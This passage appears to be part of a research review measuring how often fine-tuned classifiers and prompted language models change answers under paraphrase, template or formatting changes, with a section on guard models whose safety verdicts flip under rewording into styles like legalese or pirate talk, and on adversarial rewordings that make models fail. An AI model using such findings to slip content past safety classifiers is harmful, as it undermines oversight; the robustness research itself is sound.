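Accuracy spread, the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy over equivalent prompts, is a much poorer measure of flips. Suppose a model scores 90 per cent with one prompt and 86 per cent with another. The two prompts disagree on 4 per cent of items if every error under the first recurs under the second with the same wrong answer, and on 24 per cent if the two sets of errors don't overlap. Even two prompts that both score 90 per cent can disagree on 20 per cent of items. Faghih and colleagues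 found that, in practice, accuracy typically moved by no more than 5 points, while up to 47 per cent of paraphrase sets contained conflicting answers.

The standard deviation of accuracy over many prompts also sets a minimum for the flip rate but no useful maximum. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, those of two random prompts differ by about 1.13 standard deviations on average. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the flip rate between two prompts must therefore average at least about 2.3 per cent.

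Accuracy becomes more informative when researchers record it separately for each input. Srikanth and colleagues let θ be the share of an input's paraphrases that the model answers correctly, and define paraphrastic consistency as the probability that two paraphrases are both right or both wrong:

P_C = 1 − 2·E[θ(1 − θ)].

With two labels, 1 − P_C is the average flip rate between paraphrases. A model with 80 per cent accuracy can have a flip rate anywhere from 0 to 32 per cent. The rate is 0 (P_C = 1) if the model gets every paraphrase right for 80 per cent of the problems and every paraphrase wrong for the rest. It is 32 per cent (P_C = 0.68) if the model gets 80 per cent of the paraphrases of every problem right. With more than two labels, 1 − P_C can understate the flip rate, because it does not count changes from one wrong answer to another.

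E[θ(1 − θ)] is also the part of the variance in correctness that comes from wording. Romanou and colleagues report this part as a share of the total variance, which is A(1 − A) for a model with accuracy A. The rate at which correctness changes between two random variants is twice the wording part. If wording accounts for half the variance on a benchmark where a model scores 80 per cent, the rate is 2 × 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.2), or 16 per cent.

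Errica and colleagues use the words "sensitivity" and "consistency" for two other measures. To measure sensitivity, they put an input through 30 versions of the instruction and collect the labels. They then compute the entropy of the resulting label distribution and divide it by its maximum, ln C for C classes:

S(x) = −Σ p(y|x) ln p(y|x) / ln C.

Sensitivity is 0 if all the labels agree and 1 if they are spread evenly over the classes. It can be calculated without correct labels, but its values are higher than the matching flip rates. If three of the 30 versions give the minority label in a two-class task, sensitivity is 0.47, while two versions picked at random disagree only 18 per cent of the time. With two classes, the average flip rate between random versions is at most half the average sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 0.02 means a flip rate of no more than 1 per cent. This rate covers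 changes to the instruction, not to the input.

Their consistency measure compares the label distributions for two different inputs, x and x′, of the same true class. It equals 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. A two-class model that never flips but mislabels a tenth of a class scores 0.82 on that class, because 18 per cent of random pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. The measure therefore depends on accuracy as well as stability and does not estimate r(f, x).

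Some studies track the model's probabilities instead of its labels. The probabilities can show that a model is close to changing its answer, but only label changes count in the theorem.

### Selected items, sampled answers and artificial paraphrases

Many studies count flips only among items that the model first answers correctly, so they miss changes from wrong to right. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts a flip only when a model solves the original problem and fails the variant, and Arakelyan and colleagues drop every item that the model gets wrong at first. In a two-label task with equal accuracy on originals and variants, changes in the two directions must be equally common. If a model in such a task gets 90 per cent of the originals right and fails 5 per cent of those when they are reworded, 4.5 per cent of all items flip in each direction, so the average flip rate is 9 per cent.

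This omission matters less for the correction theorem than it might seem. The last step of Lang and colleagues' proof adds the student's error rate to the share of inputs on which the student is non-robust, so it counts twice any input that is both mislabelled and non-robust. If each input were counted once, the p in the error bound would need to include only non-robust inputs that the student labels correctly, and the relevant flip rate in the example would fall from 9 to 4.5 per cent.

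Sampling can produce flips even when the wording stays the same. The theorem treats the student as a fixed function, but a chatbot that samples its words at random may answer the same prompt differently. If it says "positive" with probability 0.9 and "negative" otherwise, two answers to an identical prompt disagree 18 per cent of the time. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes between 10 and 34 per cent of the variation in output to repeated sampling. Faghih and colleagues avoid the problem by making the model's output deterministic. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once and treat their figure for the effect of wording as an upper bound where the model samples its answers. A scoring rule that misreads free-text answers can also create spurious flips.

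Finally, the theorem requires variants to be drawn in the proportions of the data distribution, and a paraphrase generator does not draw them that way. Suppose a tester uses five styles of paraphrase equally often, and a student flips on 5 per cent of the variants in four of the styles and 30 per cent in the fifth, which is stilted. The measured average is 10 per cent. If real writers use the stilted style only 1 per cent of the time, the flip rate under the data distribution is about 5.3 per cent.

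The choice of paraphrases can bias measured flip rates in either direction. Faghih and colleagues discard paraphrases that share at least 80 per cent of their words with the original, which removes many of the mildest changes. That probably raises flip rates, since *Compared to What?* finds that answers become less consistent as harmless rewordings alter more of the text. But Romanou and colleagues suggest that language models may standardise the text they paraphrase and so make it easier to answer, which would lower flip rates. The paraphrases in Srikanth and colleagues are probably the closest to real neighbours, because people wrote them under conditions meant to reproduce how the original problems were created.

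## How often do fine-tuned classifiers change their answer when the input is paraphrased?

The evidence closest to the theorem's setting comes from classifiers fine-tuned for one task and then tested on reworded inputs. The correction theorem covers these rewordings because the instruction stays the same and a person supplying the data might have written them. Most of the numbers come from two studies, one of small models released in 2019 and 2020 and one of safety classifiers with up to 9 billion parameters. None of these models was a weak-to-strong student.

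### Six models fine-tuned on MNLI

Arakelyan and colleagues studied six published classifiers for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). All six had learned the task from MNLI, a large collection of English sentence pairs. The models were BART-large, its compressed version DistilBART, RoBERTa-large and three sizes of DeBERTa, all with fewer than a billion parameters.

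Each model was tested only on the test pairs it had labelled correctly. The language model FLAN-T5-XL reworded each hypothesis, without changing the premise, until five rewordings had passed the two-way entailment filter. Annotators found almost no faults in a sample of these rewordings. The results are any-of-5 flip rates.

| Test set | Mean accuracy | Any-of-5 flip rate, mean of six models | Lowest and highest model |
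|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (in domain) | 90% | 12.9% | 11.5%, 16.8% |
| SNLI | 87% | 16.5% | 13.4%, 23.7% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 45% | 41.3% | 30.7%, 52.3% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 32% | 48.5% | 42.8%, 57.5% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 33% | 48.2% | 42.4%, 53.2% |

The models had not trained on SNLI or ANLI, and the pairs in ANLI are unusually hard because people wrote them to fool earlier models. Arakelyan and colleagues give an out-of-domain average flip rate of 23.7 per cent, which weights each test set by its total number of pairs. But the flip rates cover only the pairs that a model first got right, and on ANLI these were a minority. Weighting by those pairs instead lowers the average to about 20 per cent.

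The ANLI figures are weak evidence about stable knowledge in any case. Random guessing among three labels scores about 33 per cent, and the models scored roughly that in the second and third rounds. Many of their correct answers must have been lucky, and there is no particular reason to expect a lucky answer to stay correct when the input is reworded.

The in-domain figure is the relevant one for weak-to-strong training, because the theorem concerns the kind of inputs the student trained on. An any-of-5 rate of 12.9 per cent puts the average flip rate between 2.6 and 12.9 per cent for the pairs first answered correctly. The true value is probably near the bottom of that range. It would be 2.7 per cent if flips fell at random, and about 3.4 per cent if they clustered as much as in Sadanandan and Behzadan's test of MedGemma-4B. In the film-review example, the highest tolerable flip rate was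 2.6 per cent at η = 0.1, and only about 0.6 per cent under the equal-weight assumption. The MNLI models are borderline at best by those limits, although the limits come from a different task and teacher. Rewording the premise as well would probably have produced more flips.

Larger models were only slightly more consistent in domain. DeBERTa's flip rate was 13.8 per cent in the base size and 11.5 per cent in both the large and extra-large sizes. Out of domain, the large model flipped less often than the base model on every test set, but the extra-large model flipped more often than the large one on SNLI and the second round of ANLI.

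DistilBART had the highest in-domain flip rate, 16.8 per cent against 12.4 per cent for BART-large, although its accuracy was only three points lower. The extra flips may come from the capacity a model loses when distillation shrinks it, rather than from learning from another model. Only the second cause would be a concern for weak-to-strong training, where the student is larger than its teacher.

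Arakelyan and colleagues also stress that about half of the flips go to the opposite label, but their count includes every change away from "neutral", which has no opposite. On MNLI pairs whose true label was entailment, only about a fifth of the flips went to contradiction, and on contradiction pairs about a third went to entailment. Most flips on these pairs therefore went to "neutral", which is a less drastic mistake.

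### Guard models

Per-item flip rates for fine-tuned text classifiers above 7 billion parameters are scarce. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, report some for guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to classify text, such as a chatbot's replies, as safe or unsafe. They tested a small and a large version each of LLaMA Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma.

The replies were responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, wrote the replies, reworded them and judged whether each rewording kept the meaning. The guard model gave every version a safety score between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as "safe". Pinneri and Louizos then sorted the original replies into three ranges by score and measured how often at least one rewording changed the label. These are the results before they applied any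 consistency training of their own:

| Guard model | Confident "unsafe" (below 0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25 to 0.75) | Confident "safe" (above 0.75) | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% | 50.9% |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% | 44.5% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% | 28.4% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% | 27.9% |
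| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% | 35.0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% | 29.8% |

The published average gives each range equal weight, regardless of how many replies fall in it. If LLaMA Guard 8B's scores were confidently safe for 95 per cent of replies, ambiguous for 4 per cent and confidently unsafe for 1 per cent, its answer would flip on about 4 per cent of all replies, rather than the published 44.5 per cent.

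Pinneri and Louizos do not report how many replies are in each range, but the percentages can be used to infer something about the counts. Granite Guardian 8B's rate of 0.06 per cent is possible only if its confident "safe" range contains at least 1,500 replies, because a single flip among fewer replies would give a higher rate. The "unsafe" ranges may contain very few replies. For example, 35.71 per cent could be 5 flips in 14 replies, and 53.12 per cent could be 17 in 32, although larger counts could produce the same percentages.

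Another of their experiments puts an upper limit on ShieldGemma's overall any-of-k rate. They recalibrated the scores by temperature scaling, which divides each score's log-odds by a constant, in this case 5, so a score of 0.98 becomes 0.69. No score crosses 0.5, so the labels and flips stay the same, but many replies move from the outer ranges into the middle, ambiguous range. ShieldGemma 9B then had a flip rate of 3.2 per cent in the ambiguous range and zero in the other two. The three ranges cover all the replies, so the overall any-of-k rate can't be above 3.2 per cent. The same reasoning gives a limit of 3.0 per cent for ShieldGemma 2B, and the published averages are roughly ten times these limits.

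ShieldGemma still isn't a good example of a consistent student. When the replies are split at 0.5 instead, 59 per cent of those that ShieldGemma 9B labelled "unsafe" flipped, against 1.1 per cent of those it labelled "safe". Since its overall flip rate was at most 3.2 per cent, it must have labelled at least 96 per cent of the replies "safe", and a classifier that nearly always gives the same answer has few chances to flip. Its accuracy was 48 per cent on BeaverTails, a separate benchmark with human safety labels. *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2021) reports an extreme case, in which a small model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases answered "equivalent" every time and so was perfectly consistent but 68 per cent accurate.

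The gap between the two labels appears in all six guard models. Between 59 and 80 per cent of the replies labelled "unsafe" flipped, but only 0.5 to 4.3 per cent of those labelled "safe". This may be partly arithmetic, because when roughly equal numbers of replies flip in each direction, the rarer label has the higher flip rate. For example, if a model labels 970 of 1,000 replies "safe" and 30 "unsafe", and rewording flips 15 replies in each direction, the flip rate is 1.5 per cent for "safe" and 50 per cent for "unsafe".

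Some of the flips may also be correct responses to faulty paraphrases. On a standard set of sentence pairs, the Qwen judge was right only 64 per cent of the time when it called two sentences equivalent, though a stricter confidence threshold raised this above 90 per cent. It should do better on sentences written as paraphrases, because only about a quarter of the pairs in that set were equivalent. Still, one published example rewords "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access", which allows authorised visitors, and LLaMA Guard 8B's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90.

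Faulty paraphrases can't explain all the changes, because Pinneri and Louizos also wrote and checked some rewordings by hand. LLaMA Guard 8B gave one standard refusal an average score of 0.999. It usually gave a high score to the rewording "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" too, but after at least one user prompt it scored that sentence 0.98 lower than the standard refusal. A very confident "safe" label can therefore flip, though Qwen's ordinary rewordings seldom caused this.

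The larger guard models did not consistently change their answers less often. Among replies labelled "unsafe", the larger version had a lower flip rate for LLaMA Guard and ShieldGemma but a higher one for Granite Guardian. Among replies labelled "safe", the larger version had a lower flip rate for LLaMA Guard and Granite Guardian but a slightly higher one for ShieldGemma.

### Where the flips fall

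A classifier turns each input into a score and compares it with a threshold. Rewording usually shifts the score a little. If the threshold is 0.5, an input that scores 0.98 needs a much larger shift to flip than one that scores 0.52. Flips should therefore be concentrated near the threshold, and most of the evidence supports this. When a paraphrase flipped the label in Arakelyan and colleagues' experiments, the model also spread its probability more evenly over the three labels. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six language models on altered French inputs. In every model, changes from a right answer to a wrong one were most common in the quarter of inputs where the chosen answer's margin over the other answers was smallest.

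*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* shows how strong this concentration can be. It measures the uncertainty of a fine-tuned model that answers questions about medical images, using the entropy of the model's answer probabilities. An item that flipped had higher entropy than a stable one in about 82 per cent of comparisons. Excluding the most uncertain fifth of the items lowered the flip rate from 12.1 to 5.7 per cent, which implies a rate of about 38 per cent within that fifth.

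How much a paraphrase differs from the original is a less useful guide to whether the classifier's answer will change. Arakelyan and colleagues measured this difference as distance in a sentence-embedding space and found that the paraphrases that caused flips were no farther from the original than the others. Lang and colleagues allow neighbourhoods defined by distance in a model's representation, but shrinking such a neighbourhood to the closest paraphrases might leave the flip rate almost unchanged.

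Models also flip more often on datasets they weren't trained on, although it is hard to separate the effect of unfamiliar inputs from that of difficult ones. The MNLI models had not trained on SNLI or ANLI. They flipped only slightly more on SNLI than on MNLI, and were nearly as accurate. They flipped much more on ANLI, where they were often guessing, so difficulty probably mattered more than unfamiliarity in that study.

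When Pinneri and Louizos rewrote replies in styles such as legalese, mock Shakespeare and pirate talk, the guard models changed their verdicts on between 6 and 49 per cent of the replies they had confidently judged safe, compared with less than 1 per cent under ordinary rewording. A real dataset would contain few such variants, so they would add little to the average flip rate that the theorem uses.

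The amount of training data may also matter. Jang and colleagues changed the punctuation in the labels before each sentence, for instance by replacing a colon with brackets. In the seven models they fine-tuned themselves, this flipped 1 to 8 per cent of answers on MNLI, which has 393,000 training pairs, and 5 to 17 per cent on a similar task with 2,500. In two ready-made T5 models, which had learned several tasks together, the same change flipped 17 per cent of one model's answers on MNLI and 94 per cent of the other's, and it flipped every answer from both on the smaller task. These are not flip rates in the theorem's sense, because a run with a fixed layout would never contain this change. They suggest that a student with few training examples may have less stable answers, but the smaller task was also harder for the models.

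A model's confidence does not guarantee that its answer is stable. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, fine-tuned language models to classify table rows written out as text. They mapped each model's answers on data with two numerical features and found scattered patches of the wrong label deep inside regions where the model should have been confident. Changing only the random seed for training moved the patches.

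Hamman and colleagues therefore score an input by examining k random points x₁, …, x_k around it in the model's embedding space. With f as the probability that the model gives to its chosen label, the score is

S(x) = (1/k) Σ f(xᵢ) − (1/k) Σ |f(x) − f(xᵢ)|,

the average confidence nearby minus the average change in confidence. On real datasets about credit, health and income, this score predicted whether retrained models would agree on an input better than the model's confidence at the input did. Numbers in a table are not paraphrases, and the patches may be peculiar to such data. But the result is a reason to measure flips directly instead of inferring them from high confidence.

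Another reason is that a score of 0.1 in a badly calibrated model may lie close to the decision boundary. The guard models' confident "unsafe" labels flipped often, and temperature scaling moved ShieldGemma's flips from the "confident" range to the "ambiguous" range without changing any labels.

### What concentration means for the bound

Concentrated flips are better for the theorem than scattered ones, because p counts each unstable input once, however often it flips. If all of a student's flips fell on the hardest fifth of a class, p would be at most 0.2, which is below the 0.26 allowed for negative reviews in the film-review example with the measured expansion.

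But the bound applies to each true class separately, and the average over all inputs can be low even when one class has a high share of non-robust inputs. Suppose 95 per cent of inputs are truly safe, with 1 per cent of them non-robust, and 5 per cent are truly unsafe, with 60 per cent of them non-robust. Only about 4 per cent of all inputs are then non-robust, but the theorem could not guarantee any correction in the unsafe class. This holds even for a student that had fixed all of its teacher's mistakes, because p would still have to be below ½ − α. The guard-model figures don't show whether this happens in practice, because Pinneri and Louizos grouped replies by the model's label, not the true one.

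Accuracy within a class also limits how often the student can flip, so classes where it is less accurate leave more room for inconsistency. If there are two labels, and originals and paraphrases are interchangeable, a student with accuracy A on a class has an average flip rate of at most 2A(1 − A) on that class. In the worst runs, Lang and colleagues' students were 96 per cent accurate on negative reviews and 65 per cent accurate on positive ones, which limits their average flip rates to 7.7 and 45.5 per cent respectively.

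The bound also covers only the inputs that the teacher labelled, which may be easier or harder than average. The keyword teacher labelled 6 per cent of the film reviews, all of which contained "incredible" or "horrible". Strong language probably makes many of these reviews easy for the student, but the ones the teacher got wrong, such as a negative review containing "incredible", are likely to be harder. A flip rate for the whole dataset would not describe either group. If a neural teacher labelled every input, the bound would cover all the difficult ones too.

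Concentrated flips could also do harm if they occur where the student should be correcting the teacher. If the reviews the teacher mislabels tend to be hard for the student too, the links between correctly and wrongly labelled reviews lie near the student's decision boundary and are the most likely to flip. Robust expansion guards against this, but a low average flip rate alone does not, as the dense version of the hundred-review example shows.

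### Ordinary and worst-case variants

The strict version of the consistency condition counts an input as non-robust if even one neighbour flips. With five paraphrases each, 12.9 per cent of the MNLI pairs had such a neighbour, and more paraphrases could only raise that share. If flips were spread randomly across pairs, 11 paraphrases would raise it to 26 per cent, the limit for negative film reviews, and 50 would raise it to 75 per cent. Real flips are concentrated in certain pairs, so the share would grow more slowly, but a paragraph can be paraphrased in far more than 50 ways.

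In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models resist inputs chosen to make them fail. They fine-tuned classifiers from two model families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The tasks included detecting spam and classifying the same IMDB film reviews that Lang and colleagues used. As in the MNLI study, they counted only inputs that the model initially classified correctly.

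Larger models failed less often on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the failure rate fell from nearly 100 per cent for the smallest Pythia model to below 20 per cent for the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters failed more often than one with 124 million. For Qwen2.5, size helped somewhat on film reviews, did not help on spam and had no clear benefit in judging which of two chatbot answers was more helpful. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was a poor predictor of these failures, as even the smallest Pythia model was 98 per cent accurate on spam.

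The failure rates also rose steadily as Howe and colleagues used more computation to search for inputs that caused failures. A rate of 20 per cent therefore applies to a particular amount of searching, and the share of inputs with at least one variant that causes a failure may be much higher. However, their altered inputs were not paraphrases that a reviewer would write, so failures on them don't directly violate a condition about paraphrase neighbourhoods.

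In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used changes closer to paraphrase, training a language model to reword factual questions so that the meaning stayed the same but other models were likely to answer wrongly. GPT-5, the most robust model they tested, failed on 10 per cent of the questions it had first answered correctly when given one rewording of each, and on 26 per cent when given five. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 37 and 74 per cent. These were prompted models writing free-text answers, so the rates do not carry over to fine-tuned classifiers. But they make it hard to assume, as the strict condition requires, that a strong model has no harmful paraphrases for most inputs.

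The average-case condition can still hold for such a model if people rarely write such difficult rewordings.

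## Does the wording or layout of the instruction still matter after fine-tuning?

The best-known measurements of inconsistency in language models come from changing the template around a fixed input text. These changes don't matter for the correction theorem if a training run uses the same template throughout. Still, the measurements are a common reason for thinking that language models are unstable, and most of them were made on models that had not been fine-tuned on the task.

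### The formatting experiments

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how far accuracy depends on details such as a colon after the word "Answer". They used few-shot prompts, which contain an instruction, one or five solved examples, and the item to classify. They also wrote a small grammar of prompt formats. A format consists of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. The grammar can change the separators, spacing, capitalisation and numbering of answer options, but never rewords a descriptor. Formats that differ only in these ways count as equivalent.

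The FormatSpread procedure samples some equivalent formats and searches for the most and least accurate among them. Testing every format on every item would take a lot of computation, so it tests formats on small batches of items. To find the most accurate format, it draws a plausible accuracy for each format before each batch, based on the results so far, and tests the format with the highest draw. It uses half of its evaluations for this search and the other half to find the least accurate format. The accuracy spread is the difference in accuracy between the two.

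On 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten formats per task, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points. The spread reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. In one task, the model must identify which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contains. Deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4 to 83 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so with the colons the model must have favoured particular wrong answers. More parameters and more examples did not eliminate the spread. Over 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

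The spread is the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy, so it grows with the number of formats tested. If the accuracies of 320 formats followed a bell curve, a spread of 6.4 points would mean a standard deviation of only about 1.1 points. GPT-3.5 was therefore fairly stable on a typical task, though very unstable on a few.

Sclar and colleagues prompted these models without fine-tuning them on the tasks. A prompted model must infer the kind of answer the user wants from the prompt, and the layout is one of its few clues. Fine-tuning supplies thousands of examples in which the same layout precedes the right kind of answer.

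### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

Some of the apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers turn a model's output into an answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve templates for each. Four of the models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Where an automatic scoring rule existed, they scored the answers both with it and with a judge model that compared each response with the reference answer.

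Multiple-choice answers were usually scored by likelihood, which picks the option label the model gives the highest probability. This can go wrong when the template asks for a sentence. One of the twelve templates tells the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice, so the natural first word is "I", and the probability of "A" or "B" at that point may be a poor guide to which option the model would go on to name. Rules that match text can also misjudge an answer because of its wording. On questions about stories, the text-matching rule gave "Fifty years" only half marks when the reference answer was "50 years".

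| | Usual scoring | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy, Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge | 28 points | 0.5 points |
| Standard deviation of accuracy, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 14.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Standard deviation of accuracy, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 3.9 points | 1.0 points |
| Agreement of model rankings between templates, ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| The same, OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
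| The same, GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| The same, MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The first three benchmarks in the lower half of the table are multiple-choice science tests, and their rows compare the same four open models under both methods. An agreement of 1 means the models rank in the same order under every template. Rankings on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, barely changed because its usual rule already recognises equivalent expressions. Llama-2 and the first Mistral are older models, so greater stability in newer models does not fully explain the low figures under the judge.

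Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their results support this for average accuracy on their benchmarks. They did not rerun the few-shot classification tasks on which Sclar and colleagues found the largest spreads, so nobody knows how much of the 76-point spread would remain under different scoring. The earlier experiments did compare two scoring methods. A single small formatting change moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24 per cent of cases when the output had to begin with the expected answer, but in only 11 per cent when the researchers ranked the valid answers by probability.

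Stable accuracy can also hide changes on individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. Gemma-2's accuracy on the whole of ARC-Challenge varied by only half a point between templates, but on 14 per cent of the marked questions its answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. The same happened on 48 per cent of the marked questions from GPQA Diamond, which is much harder.

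Those are any-of-12 rates, but the same data allow an estimate of the average rate for two templates. The published agreement statistic for ARC-Challenge (Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement) is 0.77. With an accuracy of about 90 per cent, this implies that two random templates disagree about whether the answer is correct on roughly 4 per cent of questions. The standard deviation of half a point implies only that the rate is at least about 0.6 per cent. The 4 per cent estimate is based on only 50 questions and one prompted model.

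A flip counts in the correction theorem whether it comes from the model's "real" opinion or from the scoring rule, because the student is the whole function from input to label, including the rule for reading off the label. So if users of a student compare the probabilities of two label words, a flip in that comparison is a real flip. Fine-tuning should make such flips less common, because it trains the model to put one of the label words at the exact position used for scoring.

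### One fixed instruction, before and after training

*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) is the most direct test of ordinary fine-tuning. The task was to label a passage "Relevant" or "Irrelevant" depending on whether it answers a search query. The main models were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all already trained to follow general instructions. Each run trained a small set of added weights for three passes through 10,000 query–passage pairs from MS MARCO, a web-search dataset. Positive pairs came from human relevance judgments, and negative pairs used other passages retrieved for the same query, so none of the labels came from a weaker model.

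Each training run used one instruction throughout. Instruction A was a short question about whether the passage answers the query. Instruction B added a long definition of relevance, which excluded passages that only touch on the topic. Choi repeated each training run with three random seeds, and tested each model before and after training with ten paraphrased instructions that matched neither A nor B.

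For each query in the test set, the model reordered 100 candidate passages by how much more probable it rated "Relevant" than "Irrelevant". nDCG@10 measures the quality of this ranking and is high when the most relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten. Instruction sensitivity is the standard deviation of nDCG@10 across the ten instructions, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Model | Before training | After training with A | After training with B |
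|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.05 | 2.65 | 2.99 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.32 | 1.43 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.26 | 0.86 | 1.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.74 | 1.65 | 1.55 |

In the two smaller Qwen3 models, sensitivity fell by 54 to 71 per cent, and all four 95 per cent confidence intervals exclude zero. Scores rose most with the wordings that had worked worst. Before training, the 1.7B model scored 20 points with one terse instruction and 48 with its best one. After training with A, it scored 48 and 54 with the same two instructions.

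The 8B model was already fairly insensitive to the wording and layout of the instruction. Its sensitivity fell by 0.39 points after training with A and rose by 0.63 after training with B, but both confidence intervals include zero. Sensitivity was 1.03 points higher after training with B than with A (interval 0.21 to 1.73), with the same direction for all three seeds. This difference is clearer than either change because both changes are measured from the same uncertain starting value, which cancels in the subtraction. Training with a third instruction, C, gave almost the same difference from A. Choi could not tell what made A better, because there were only three training instructions and they differed in both length and detail.

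The higher figure for B mostly reflects uneven improvement. After training with B, the 8B model's average score rose from 71.0 to 72.9 points, and it improved on eight of the ten test instructions. It did worst on the tersest one, which asks only whether the passage answers the query. The model may have come to rely on the long definition of relevance it always saw during training, although the experiment does not establish this.

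Results from the two models in other families are inconclusive. Gemma-2-9B was also less sensitive after training with A than with B for all three seeds, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Mistral-7B showed no such pattern, and its sensitivity hardly changed under either instruction. A student of about this size may therefore gain little stability from ordinary fine-tuning.

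Using Qwen3-8B and a product-search dataset called ESCI, Choi also compared free generation, where the model writes its answer, with forced choice, where the researcher takes whichever label has the higher probability. With free generation, sensitivity rose from 1.21 points to 1.41 or 1.71, depending on the training instruction. With forced choice, it went from 1.36 to 1.19 or 1.38. Badly formatted answers can't explain the difference, since 99.8 per cent of the written answers were valid labels.

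This comparison is weaker than the first. The published accuracies before training are all multiples of 1/600, which suggests a test set of 600 items, where a difference of 0.2 points would be about one answer. The changes also have no confidence intervals. The ESCI results are a reason to keep the scoring method fixed when comparing models, but they are weak evidence that fine-tuning made this model more sensitive.

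None of the sensitivity figures on MS MARCO can be converted into a flip rate. If a new instruction lowered every passage's score by the same amount, many labels could change from "Relevant" to "Irrelevant" while the ranking, and therefore nDCG@10, stayed the same. Passages can also swap ranks without any labels changing.

### General instruction training

Instruction tuning is a broader kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests by training it on examples of many tasks in many wordings. In *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) compared the original LLaMA-7B with ten versions, each tuned on a different instruction dataset. They tested each model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, using three instructions. Across these instructions, accuracy had a spread of 1.6 points for the original model and 0.2 to 1.1 points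 for the tuned versions.

The improvement was less clear when the models had to complete factual statements in several wordings. The original model gave the same answer to 81.9 per cent of paraphrases, and the tuned versions to between 80.5 and 84.8 per cent. Falcon-7B, a model from another family, did not become more stable on either test. Its MMLU spread stayed at 3.8 points and its factual consistency fell from 76.2 to 72.2 per cent. Falcon scored about 25 per cent on MMLU, the rate expected from guessing among four options, so its spread there is weak evidence of how stable its knowledge is. Fierro and colleagues suggest that their prompts may not have suited the model.

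A larger comparison supports the same conclusion but measures a different quantity. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 open models with five templates that differed in details such as capital letters and separators. It split each model's score for the correct answer into contributions from individual words and from combinations of words. For instance, the pair "green hand" contributes the meaning "beginner", which neither word has alone. The paper's metric is the average relative change in the important contributions when the template changes. It ranges from 0, when nothing changes, to 2, when every important contribution changes sign or appears in only one of the two templates.

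Almost all the instruction-tuned models had lower values than their base models, and larger models had lower values than smaller ones in the same series. Qin and colleagues call the first effect "supervised fine-tuning", but they compared published general-purpose models and did not train any model on a single task. The values ranged from 1.27 to 1.75, so even the most stable model was far from zero. This does not mean that its answers usually changed, because in the examples Qin and colleagues examined, 60 to 80 per cent of the important contributions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Still, models that change their answers less tend to have lower values.

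A weak-to-strong student may start from an instruction-tuned model, as Choi's models did, and so inherit whatever stability instruction tuning provides. Weak-to-strong training may not add to that stability in the same way, because a student trained with a fixed template sees only one wording rather than the many used in instruction tuning.

### Overfitting to the training prompt

A model trained on only one wording may come to depend on it. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) reports this in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a goal instead of showing it correct answers. The models moved around a grid of objects in one text-based world and attempted household tasks in another. At each step, a prompt listed the goal, the possible actions, the inventory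 and what the model could observe.

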